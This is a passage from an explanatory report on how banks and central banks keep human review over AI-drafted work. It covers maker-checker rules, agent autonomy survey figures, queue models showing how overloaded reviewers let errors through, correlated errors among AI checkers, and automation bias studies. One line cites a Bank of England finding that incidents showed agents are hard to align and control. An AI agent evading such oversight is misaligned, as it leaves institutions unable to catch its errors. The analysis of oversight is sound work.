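# Human review and control of AI-assisted decisions in banks and central banks

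## How banks and central banks make decisions, and where AI enters

Banks make most of their important decisions in stages, with a different person responsible for each. One employee prepares a loan file, a payment or a risk report, and another checks it. A committee decides on larger sums, and auditors review months later whether everyone did their job. Central banks, which set interest rates and watch over the stability of the financial system, also have to explain their decisions to the public. Since 2022, banks and central banks have begun to use generative AI, which produces text, computer code and other content on request, for the preparatory work. People still give most of the approvals. Human review and control of AI-assisted decisions refers to an institution's arrangements for making sure that someone with enough knowledge, time and authority can catch a mistake before it does harm.

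### One business loan, from application to audit

Suppose a bakery company asks its bank for £2 million to build a second plant. The steps below are common in commercial lending, though names and thresholds vary between banks.

A relationship manager, the employee who looks after the customer, collects the bakery's accounts, its forecasts and details of its collateral, the property that the bank may sell if the company fails to repay. A credit analyst uses this material to write a credit paper that describes the business, estimates how likely it is to default and recommends a decision. Much of the assessment depends on the cash the company generates in a year, divided by the interest and repayments it would owe in that year. The bakery generates £600,000 and would owe £400,000, so its ratio is 1.5, above the bank's minimum of 1.25.

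But £150,000 of that cash came from the one-off sale of an old warehouse. Without it, the ratio is £450,000 divided by £400,000, or 1.125, and the application falls short. The finished paper looks sound, so a reviewer finds the mistake only by going back to the accounts and checking where the cash came from, which takes far longer than reading the paper.

A credit officer in the risk department does that job and gains nothing if the loan is made. Banks usually limit the size of loan each officer may approve alone. Larger loans go to a credit committee of senior lending and risk managers, who discuss the paper and approve the loan, refuse it or attach conditions, such as requiring the bakery's owners to put in more of their own money. The minutes record the decision and its terms. The officer's review and the committee's meeting are both checkpoints, points in a process where a named person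 must examine, approve or stop something.

After a loan is approved, one operations employee enters the amount, interest rate, repayment dates and account number. A colleague checks these entries against the signed agreement and releases the payment. Under this rule, which bankers call maker-checker, one person prepares a transaction or document and another approves it. Payment software commonly enforces the rule by blocking the same user from doing both. The rule guards against fraud as well as mistakes, since a dishonest maker needs an accomplice. Credit decisions follow the same logic, with the analyst as maker and the officer or committee as checker.

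While the bakery owes money, bank staff read its new accounts each year, update the value of the collateral and estimate how much to set aside in case the company cannot pay. Internal auditors later take a sample of loans and check whether the right person approved each one and whether the ratio was based on cash that would recur. By then the bakery has spent the money, but the auditors can still find patterns, such as analysts across a whole region counting one-off sales as income, and the bank can then correct the practice.

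### The three lines of defence

Banks call the division of labour behind this sequence the three lines of defence. The first line is the business, which makes the loan, earns the income from it and answers for the risk. In the bakery's case, this is the relationship manager, the analyst and the operations staff. The second line is the risk and compliance departments, which set lending standards and limits, challenge individual proposals and check that the bank obeys the law. The third line is internal audit, which independently examines whether the other two work. It reports to the board of directors so that the managers it examines cannot suppress its findings.

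The scheme depends on each line doing its own work. If the credit officer reads only the summary that the business wrote, two people sign the bakery's file but only one has checked it. Only the business handles every loan, while risk staff typically concentrate on the larger or more doubtful ones and auditors see a sample.

### Policy decisions at a central bank

When a central bank sets interest rates, staff economists prepare forecasts and briefings, committee members question the staff and debate with one another, and then each member votes. The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee decide this way, and the Bank publishes the result with minutes. Its Financial Policy Committee, which oversees financial stability, also publishes its reasoning. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), members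 kept the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra cushion against losses that they can raise or lower as risks change, at 2%. They did so because household and company debt was low by historical standards, banks had plenty of capital, and nothing suggested that banks were cutting lending to protect their capital. The record also lists the twelve members present and a Treasury official who had no vote.

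A bank can audit a sample of its loans because it makes thousands of them, and defaults eventually reveal many of the bad ones. A central bank's policy committee makes only a handful of decisions a year, each of which affects the whole economy, and economists may disagree for years about whether a decision was a mistake. Much of the control therefore comes from the debate before the vote and the reasons published afterward.

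### The terms for people working beside AI

Generative AI can draft the bakery's credit paper in minutes. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human involvement. It could request missing accounts from the bakery, calculate the ratio, write the paper and set up the payment. The Financial Policy Committee used a similar definition in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), adding that such systems use tools, learn from feedback and adapt to changing surroundings.

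Two arrangements for supervising an agent recur in the literature. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. The agent prepares the £2 million payment, and an employee releases it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. The agent would release payments itself while an employee monitored them on a screen. This avoids making every payment wait for approval, but it protects the bank only if the employee notices a problem in time to stop or reverse the payment.

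Neither arrangement guarantees that a person really checks the AI's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when checking it would have revealed an error. For example, a credit officer might see a ratio of 1.5 in a fluent, well-organised paper and approve the loan without opening the accounts, which would have shown that the ratio was wrong. The bank's records would still show that a person approved the loan.

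### How far AI had entered by late 2026

Lenders that use AI do so mainly in the steps around the lending decision. In 2025 the Bank of England's committee reported that some firms used AI techniques to screen applicants, score applications, set prices and estimate losses. These were often established statistical methods, such as models that combine many small decision trees. The committee judged that AI in credit risk management was still at a very early stage overall.

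Accounting advisers interviewed in July 2026 for *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) described a similar boundary in American banks. AI refreshes a borrower's credit score, updates the property's value, checks whether the owner has put it up for sale and matches terms across loan documents, but bank staff still decide how much to set aside for bad loans. Gabe Nachand of the advisory firm Baker Tilly said this is because regulators and auditors want to know which factors produced the estimate and why it differs from one loan to the next, and some AI tools cannot show this. This evidence comes from a few advisers, but the larger surveys found a similar pattern.

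The widest of these surveys is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). It surveyed 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026: 203 financial technology companies, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other authorities. Among the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI and 52% were adopting AI agents, though more than half of those adopting agents were still running pilots. Agent adoption was 45% among traditional institutions, which include banks, and 57% among financial technology companies. The most common uses of AI were internal, led by process automation at 79%, while 54% of firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. Participation was voluntary and firms assessed themselves. More than a third of the financial firms had 50 employees or fewer, so the averages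 are a poor guide to large banks.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) has more recent and more detailed figures. The Bank ran the survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK conduct regulator, and published the results on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that answered, 105 completed the full version, which asked how much freedom they gave their AI agents. The table draws on the account of the survey in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

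| What the agents may do | Where the person stands | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support a decision | A person decides | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | People set the rules beforehand | 46% |
| Act, but ask for approval of certain actions | In the loop for those actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with broad autonomy | On the loop at most | 2% |

The shares add up to well over 100% because many firms run agents at several levels. The 46% matters most for review, since an agent that works within set rules can act without anyone approving each item. So far, agents seldom do so where a customer's money is at stake. No more than 9% of firms used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the following year. Productivity and coding agents were the most widespread. Agents wrote to customers automatically in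 16% of firms, a share that would reach 34% if firms carried out their plans.

The share of firms using AI also doesn't show how unevenly its use is spread. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten largest users among the respondents ran 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms classed as highly material, meaning those in which an error could do the most harm. Review problems are therefore likely to appear first in a few institutions.

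AI use is rising, but it is unclear how fast. The share of UK respondents using any AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that both the respondents and the questions changed between the last two surveys. Results can also vary widely depending on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a general business survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of finance and property firms had adopted AI, when the regulators' latest figure was about 75%. Smaller firms adopt AI much less often, which probably explains part of the gap.

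Figures from Hong Kong vary in the same way. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) reports a study there in which 13% of financial institutions had implemented agents and 56% planned to. The city's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026 and found that 30% used agents and another 25% were piloting them, according to HK01's Chinese-language news story *代理型AI席捲金融業*. The regulator also said it wants controls in proportion to an agent's permissions and potential impact, and does not require a person to approve every output or action, which leaves firms room to put people on the loop.

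At its March 2026 meeting, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee saw little evidence that firms were using advanced AI to make core decisions such as whether to lend. One survey seems to show much greater use of AI in credit decisions. FT Longitude, a research company, questioned 300 banking leaders in 31 countries for a study with the software companies SAS and Microsoft. According to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 82% said their banks already used generative AI for decision-making, and 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031.

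The two findings are compatible if a bank that lets AI draft a credit paper for an officer to approve counts as using AI "for decision-making", which is a natural way to answer the question. They also differ in scope, since the committee examined the UK and the study covered banks worldwide. Both of the study's sponsors sell the technology. The 76% is a forecast by people with reason to sound ambitious, though it does indicate to regulators what banks intend to do.

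In March the committee judged more broadly that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that presented systemic risk, a danger to the financial system as a whole. It said this was because firms had concluded that they could not interpret or predict advanced AI well enough for its gains to outweigh its risks in their most important work. That conclusion would change if the technology improved, and the committee warned that the risks could grow rapidly. It asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to look further at AI agents in payments and financial markets.

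Eight months later, the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, but it called for safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, adds that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control agents, individually or in groups.

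Banks cannot pass responsibility to the software. According to Legal 500, four UK regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority, stated in October 2026 that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the duties of the organisation that deploys it. So a person still has to approve the important items, and AI is producing more of them. The strain appears first in software development, the financial industry's most mature use of AI. In the Cambridge survey, 42% of firms had fully deployed AI for writing software. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's assessment is that the volume and speed of AI-written code make traditional manual review increasingly ineffective, though it did not measure missed errors. The same pressure can reach credit files, research notes and risk reports.

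Review capacity is the number of items a team can check properly in a given time. If a credit officer needs three hours to check a file like the bakery's, including going back to the accounts, the officer can check twelve files in a 36-hour week. AI speeds up drafting, but when analysts using it deliver thirty files a week, the officer can still properly check only twelve.

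## Why review falls behind: volume, waiting time and missed errors

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities across countries, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* for consultation. Its case studies, from unnamed institutions, include figures on how much AI speeds up drafting. A medium-sized regional bank built an assistant for lending to small and medium-sized businesses. It extracts figures from the applicant's documents, drafts the narrative and lists risks. A preliminary credit proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. At a large insurer, underwriters receive about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. They used to need one business day for a simple case and two or three for a complex one. An AI system now drafts the assessment in about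 45 seconds.

Both figures measure how long it takes to get a draft. Underwriters still review the insurer's assessments and approvers have to judge the bank's proposals, but the Board gives no times for either. The insurer's 4,000 requests come to about 190 each working day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take more than five people reviewing six hours a day. The bank reported that its assistant extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy. If the true figure were 85%, about one extracted item in seven would be wrong, and someone would have to find those errors.

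Faster drafting can also create more to review. A global bank in the same report halved the time its relationship managers spent preparing for corporate clients, and they held about three times as many conversations with them. Some of those conversations will presumably lead to proposals that the risk department has to examine. PCBB's *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2026), a newsletter article for community banks, argues that if credit memos arrive twice as fast but approvals take as long as before, the bank as a whole is no faster. PCBB offers no data, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the premise.

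McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of an AI agent's variable running cost, the part that rises with each task, while fees for the underlying AI model make up 20 to 25%. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on such projects, presents the estimate as its own analysis and doesn't explain the method. The estimate covers only customer service in banking. Agents that write code, for instance, have much larger model fees.

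If McKinsey's estimates are roughly right, a manager who wants to save money will look at oversight first. Halving oversight would cut the variable cost by 35 to 37.5%, compared with 10 to 12.5% for halving the model fees. McKinsey expects experts to review only 10 to 20% of the runs of an agent that opens customer accounts, and it advises companies to redesign their processes so that fewer cases need a person. That is a real saving if fewer cases go wrong, but a company can report the same saving just by reviewing fewer cases.

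### One reviewer and a growing queue

Suppose a credit officer who checks smaller loans than the bakery's has 360 minutes a day for review and needs 30 minutes to check a file properly. The officer can review 12 files a day. Files can still queue when only 11 arrive each day, because they arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. If the officer runs out of work for an hour on a quiet morning, that hour can't be used to check the six files that arrive together in the afternoon.

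The simplest queue model assumes that files arrive at random and that review times vary randomly around their average. The average time a file spends in the system, from arrival to the end of its review, is then:

average time in days = 1 / (12 − files arriving per day)

The denominator is the officer's spare capacity. When six files arrive a day, the average time to return a file is one sixth of a day, or an hour, half of it spent waiting. At 10 files a day the average is half a day, and at 11.5 it is two days, with an average of 23 files on the officer's desk. At 12 or more, the average has no limit, because the queue keeps growing for as long as files arrive at that rate. An officer who is busy 96% of the time therefore takes four times as long to return a file as one who is busy 83% of the time, even though both check each file equally well.

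*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general version of this model to study work that AI drafts and people check. In that version, waiting time depends on how busy the reviewers are, how long a task takes on average and how much that time varies. If each of the officer's reviews took exactly 30 minutes, the wait would halve, but the limit would still be 12 files a day.

If AI raises the number of files from 10 a day to 30 and the officer still spends 30 minutes on each, the backlog grows by 18 files a day. After four working weeks it holds 360 files, and a new file waits six weeks for review.

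### What happens when the reviewer speeds up

Few banks would accept that. The officer is more likely to clear all 30 files every day by spending 12 minutes on each. The queue disappears, but the problem becomes escaped errors, which are mistakes that pass review and take effect.

To estimate how many errors reviewers might miss, assume that 5% of files contain an error and that a reviewer who spends t minutes on a file misses a share e^(−t/15) of the errors. Under this rule the reviewer misses 45% of errors after 12 minutes, 37% after 15 and 14% after 30. The reviewer finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before, since the obvious mistakes turn up first.

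Before AI, the bank handled 10 files a day, 5% of them contained an error, and the check missed 14% of those errors. That gave 0.07 escaped errors a day, or about one every three weeks. With AI, the bank handles 30 files a day with the same 5% error rate, but the check misses 45% of the errors. That gives 0.67 escaped errors a day, or two every three days. Output has tripled, but escaped errors have risen tenfold because there are three times as many errors to catch and the shorter check misses each one 3.3 times as often. The table compares this with the bank's other options.

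| Arrangement | Files a day | Files with an error | Minutes per file | Escaped errors a day | Share of files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer before AI | 10 | 5% | 30 | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| One officer clears every AI-drafted file | 30 | 5% | 12 | 0.67 | 2.2% |
| The same, with half as many errors in the drafts | 30 | 2.5% | 12 | 0.34 | 1.1% |
| One officer checks 12 files fully and passes 18 unread | 30 | 5% | 30 or 0 | 0.98 | 3.3% |
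| Three officers | 30 | 5% | 30 | 0.20 | 0.7% |

Halving the error rate still leaves five times as many escaped errors as before. To get back to 0.07 a day, the share of drafts with an error would have to fall from 5% to 0.5%. A bank that makes more loans may reasonably tolerate more mistakes in total, but even with the better drafts, the share of files with an escaped error is more than 50% higher than before. Better tools for the officer would also help. If AI linked each figure to its source, so that 7.5 minutes of checking was as effective as 15, about 0.30 errors a day would escape, still more than four times the original number. When the files all look alike, the officer catches more errors by dividing the day evenly among them than by reading some and skipping the rest, though sorting them by risk first could work better than either.

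These numbers are illustrative. A bank would have to estimate its own error rate and its own figure to replace the 15 minutes, and the tenfold rise depends on officers and files behaving as the formula assumes. Bartolucci and Vivo use a curve of the same shape but add a floor for mistakes that no amount of review would reveal. Suppose one file in a hundred contained such a mistake, as the bakery's would if its accounts did not show the warehouse sale separately. Escaped errors would then rise from 0.15 to 0.84 a day. That is less than a tenfold rise, but more errors get through both before and after.

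Real-world evidence supports the direction of the effect, though not its size. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were, on average, less likely to be valid.

The officer in this example does not have to be careless. Bartolucci and Vivo work out what a sensible reviewer would do who can judge a draft's riskiness at a glance, and who knows that each minute spent on it delays every file behind it. The reviewer's best policy is to pass a draft unchecked if its chance of containing an error is below this threshold:

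threshold = cost of the delay that checking causes / (speed at which checking finds errors × loss from an escaped error)

As the queue lengthens, the harm from delay grows, and so does the probability of error a reviewer will accept without a proper check. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's numerical examples, risky drafts become more common, the average wait more than doubles, and this threshold rises from 11% to 33%. The reviewer now passes a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, which would previously have been checked properly. Bartolucci and Vivo get this result without assuming any automation bias, and experiments on reviewers are needed to measure how much that bias adds.

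### When mistakes come back as work

An error that reviewers miss often comes back to them as a complaint, an audit finding or a loan file to repair. Bartolucci and Vivo include this rework in the time that using AI takes. In their main example, a task takes an hour on average by hand. With an AI draft, review takes half an hour, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that takes more than two hours to fix. The average falls to 51 minutes, so AI saves time on the typical task.

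The queue can still get longer, because a few very long jobs hold up everything behind them. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait once there is enough work to keep a manual team busy more than about 76% of the time. An overloaded team can stop its queue from growing by moving enough of its work to AI, provided that review time plus expected rework is less than the time needed to do the whole task by hand.

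That result is encouraging for a team that both drafts and checks. Under maker-checker, however, the analyst saves time on drafting and the credit officer receives more files to review. Bartolucci and Vivo treat all staff as a single pool and acknowledge this as a limitation, because AI could relieve junior staff while overloading the senior people who check their work. A bank can move some analysts into review, but they need enough experience to challenge a credit paper.

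The rework is also easy to miss in credit. A bad loan may take years to fail, and then a different department deals with it. A bank that measures only drafting and approval times would record a saving from the day it introduced AI. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend following each task after it leaves the team, and they warn that rare, expensive failures take a long time to show up in the data. Their paper is theoretical, and they have not tested it on any organisation.

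### Limiting what enters review

Naito's paper proposes controlling how many items arrive for review instead of asking reviewers to keep up. Its starting condition is that V × L must not exceed C, where V is the number of items to review in a given period, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. The credit officer's 12 files, at 30 minutes each, take up all 360 available minutes.

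If the load, V × L, grows by a steady percentage every year while capacity, C, grows by a steady amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. If the load grows by 30% a year and the number of reviewers is otherwise constant, doubling the reviewers once would delay the overload by only 2.6 years, and a permanent 95% cut in the load would delay it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

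Naito wants to slow submissions without anyone having to judge their content on arrival, because a person doing so would use up review time and an AI system might get it wrong. The institution would score each submission on things it can count, such as pages, claims and references, compared with the typical submission in the field. It would also cap the hours its reviewers spend, at 100 a week, say, and carry unfinished work over to the next week. Anyone who exceeded the score limit or a personal quota could still submit, but only after giving up some of their own time. In the paper's example, they would wait at an office that checks identity, for two hours if the submission is slightly oversized and sixteen if it is eight times the limit. Naito uses the office wait to show that such a scheme is possible, but does not recommend it in practice because it would burden people who are disabled,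 poor or far away.

In a simulation with 100,000 combinations of assumed growth rates and other values, hiring and training alone kept load within capacity until the fifth year in the median case, and the full scheme did so until the eighth. The three-year gain depends heavily on the score continuing to work. If people learned to write in ways that evade the score within about six years, the full scheme outlasted hiring and training alone in fewer than half of the runs. Naito thinks AI could teach them to do so in one or two years, and considers the quotas and the cap on hours more durable.

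Naito limits the argument to fields where errors do severe harm, no mechanical test can settle whether an item is correct, a person or institution answers for mistakes, and anyone may submit items. Patent offices and scientific journals fit well, but a bank's credit department fits only in part. Bad loans can do serious harm, and the bank answers for them. Software can check the arithmetic of the bakery's ratio, but it usually takes judgment to tell whether the cash will recur. The credit department differs most clearly on the last condition, because the bank employs the analysts who submit the files and can tell them how many to prepare. Naito excludes a similar case, AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls the volume and supervision may keep pace.

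Steady growth is doubtful for credit as well, since a bakery does not need to finance a second plant every month. Faster drafting might clear a backlog and make smaller loans worth considering, but the increase from 10 files to 30 could happen only once. In that case three officers would bring escaped errors back to 0.7% of files, and the bank could pay for them out of what it saves on drafting. Naito's simulation is much less favourable to the scheme when volume grows by 5% a year or less. The scheme then outlasted hiring in 49% of the runs and did worse in 33%, partly because running the score uses money that could go to hiring reviewers.

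Review volume is more likely to grow steadily where outsiders or machines determine how many items arrive. Customers could use their own AI tools to apply to many lenders at once, and AI coding assistants have no natural limit on how much code they produce. Regulators may also increase the time each item needs. The Financial Stability Board's final guidance, issued in October, calls for more intensive human oversight of AI agents in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A bank that follows the guidance will spend longer on some items while the number of items rises.

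A bank can adopt the cap on hours without the rest of the scheme. For instance, it could stop analysts from submitting a new file while the officer already has ten waiting. Naito shows that a cap protects reviewers from overload but does not by itself stop the backlog growing. If AI drafts 30 files a day, 18 would still pile up outside the officer's queue. The manager would be able to see them, whereas a manager cannot tell from the approval records whether a check took 12 minutes or 30. The manager would then have to hire more reviewers, ask for fewer drafts or decide openly which loans can have a shorter check. The cap should count hours rather than files, since a quota of files gives analysts a reason to pack more into each one.

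### Using AI to check AI

One objection is that AI can do the reviewing too, since it can read 30 credit files in minutes and does not get tired. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board described "AI-in-the-loop", in which AI helps people monitor other AI systems and alerts them to problems, and said this might become necessary as institutions use AI more widely.

A second AI system helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the example above, the 30 drafts contain 1.5 errors a day. If an AI checker catches 80% of every kind of error, 0.30 a day reach the officer, who still spends 12 minutes on each file and misses 0.13, about twice as many as before AI. Now suppose half of the errors come from something the two systems have in common, and the checker misses all of those but catches 80% of the rest. Then 0.90 errors a day reach the officer, who misses 0.40, six times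 as many as before AI.

Several studies have found that AI models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

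AI models' forecasts overlap in a similar way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors removes only about 15% of the error variance when the errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% when the correlation is 0.2. The OpenAI model was GPT-4o, which is now old, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. This is probably because they get the easy questions right and fail on the same hard ones.

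The same study found more agreement between models that came from the same developer, shared a basic design or were of similar size. When two related models from Meta were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, on questions where chance alone would produce a match a third of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. Across four pairs tested on difficult science questions, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%, so the choice of pair can matter a great deal. Part of the overlap comes from the questions themselves, since some lead almost every model to the same wrong answer.

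The models in these tests answered questions separately, but a checker has the advantage of being able to compare a draft with its sources. What the checker reads is therefore at least as important as who built it. If it reads only the bakery's credit paper, it will arrive at the same ratio of 1.5 and confirm the mistake, even if it comes from a different developer. If it has to list where the cash came from in the original accounts, it has a good chance of finding the warehouse sale. Ordinary software, which will not share the drafting model's misreadings, can then redo the division. The same caution applies to PCBB's suggestion that managers use AI to summarise and rank the work awaiting them, because a summary of the credit paper would repeat the 1.5.

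Naito objects to AI checkers for a different reason. A checker that is sometimes wrong needs checking too, and a person who relies on one that nobody has verified is approving something that nobody has reviewed. This is a sound objection to untested checkers, but not to all checkers. A bank can measure a checker's reliability without re-examining every result by planting known errors in a sample of files and counting how many the checker misses, much as it tests other models before relying on them. The planted errors should include mistakes that the drafting system has made, since a checker may do well on a random sample and still miss most of those.

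## How well people catch AI mistakes

The estimates for the credit officer assumed that someone who spends long enough on a file will find most of its errors. In experiments, people's performance is more uneven. They sometimes accept wrong outputs because they trust the machine too much (automation bias), and sometimes reject correct ones because they distrust it even when it performs better than people do (algorithm aversion). A bank that only warns its staff against trusting AI may approve fewer bad loans but also refuse more good customers.

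Much of the evidence comes from laboratories. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most studies in the field either give people artificial checking tasks or discuss oversight in theory. Lending is a partial exception, since some researchers have worked with real lenders and their staff.

### Loan officers, bankers and auditors

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. They varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

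Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gain came from the few cases in which a person corrected its mistakes. Evaluators were best at spotting these mistakes when the algorithm's stated reasons were inconsistent with each other. Showing the reasons barely changed how often people disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their disagreements more useful. People who disagreed too often made the decisions worse. Most of the improvement came from refusing fewer borrowers who would have repaid.

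Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers at a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. An AI model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then interviewed the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. The officers often overruled the model, which had recommended refusing about 61% of the loans they approved. Their decisions earned the lender an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if it had followed the model.

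On about 43% of the loans, however, the officers' changes reduced the profit. Officers added the most value when they learned information the model did not have, such as whether a borrower's children would help to repay. They added less when the borrower came from their home town or when they asked for documents the model had already processed. Those documents contained structured data, which a statistical model handles well.

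The estimate of profit under the model's terms assumes that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on those terms. The officers earned more partly because they lent larger sums. The lender recovered the principal on nearly all its loans, so Chen and colleagues could not test whether the officers prevented defaults.

Lending staff in experiments often give AI advice too little weight. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to judge simplified versions of real applications. Specialists who saw the AI's risk score were about two percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and perfect use of the score would have added roughly another ten. The specialists had no information the AI lacked, so the experiment measures how well people use good advice but provides little evidence of how well they spot bad advice.

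*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes a larger experiment, in which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. About a third decided without AI, and the other 951 saw an AI's grades as guidance. Even when one applicant's grade was much higher, those who saw the grades chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money.

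Their reluctance to follow the AI did not protect the applicants. One version of the AI favoured men and Germans, and the researchers had told the people using it that it took gender and nationality into account. These users followed it as readily as another group followed a fair version, and their choices shifted against women and Italians. So an institution can't take frequent disagreement with the AI as proof that its reviewers are catching the errors that matter.

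Auditors can trust their tools too little or too much. Gies College of Business (2026) reports experiments in which auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate discounted good advice based on AI output. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes another experiment, in which auditors' faith in a sophisticated data tool swayed their conclusions. The effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors were overlooking signs of misstatement.

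*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank in which bankers had the final say over AI investment advice. It found no evidence that they overrode the advice inefficiently.

### Errors inside a finished document

In most of these lending studies, people responded to a score or a recommendation. A credit paper is harder to check because it makes dozens of statements, and the reviewer has to find the wrong one. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) tested 1,440 investment memos that four AI agents wrote about 30 public companies over 12 quarters. The researchers split the memos into 77,272 claims, about 54 per memo, and compared each with the company's official disclosures. One memo on Home Depot stated in three sections that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although its earnings release reported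 a rise of 0.8%.

The wrong claims in a memo aren't marked. If 1% of claims were wrong and the errors fell at random, about 42% of memos with 54 claims would contain at least one error. A reviewer who checks ten claims in a 54-claim memo and finds them all correct has learned little about the other 44.

People also check AI output less well than they think. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect that nothing on the screen revealed. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Many ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of it and misread it. Confirming that the ratio in a credit paper was divided correctly is a similar check, because it would not reveal the bakery's warehouse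 sale.

Questioning the AI is not an independent check. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4, now an old model, to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When the consultants asked it to clarify or justify its answer, it often produced persuasive arguments for that answer. An officer who asks the drafting system whether the bakery's cash will recur may get a convincing defence of the mistake.

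There is less evidence on whether fraud and money-laundering teams miss AI errors. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. Analysts reported that an AI-written summary helped them form an initial hypothesis faster than a chart of ten numerical factors. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals gave higher ratings to explanations that traced the path of suspicious transactions. Neither result shows whether analysts notice when an explanation is wrong, and a wrong summary could do harm by leading them to a wrong hypothesis faster.

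A survey covered in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* found that 26% of respondents knew of AI errors that had reached boards or external audiences, a figure that excludes errors nobody noticed.

### How common automation bias is

Researchers have measured automation bias more directly in medicine, where they can compare a doctor's reading of a scan with a known answer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a 2023 randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. The bias appeared at every level of expertise, but the clinicians still performed better with AI than without it.

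The 45.5% is a share of the errors, not of all decisions. If clinicians with AI help got 15 cases in 100 wrong, automation bias would explain about seven of those errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reported automation bias in about 7% of pathologists' AI-assisted decisions, and AI again improved performance overall.

Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. The studies that gave experts a task from their own jobs found weak or no evidence of the bias.

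This is good news for banks, because their credit officers are experts doing their own jobs, but a few of the medical results are much worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

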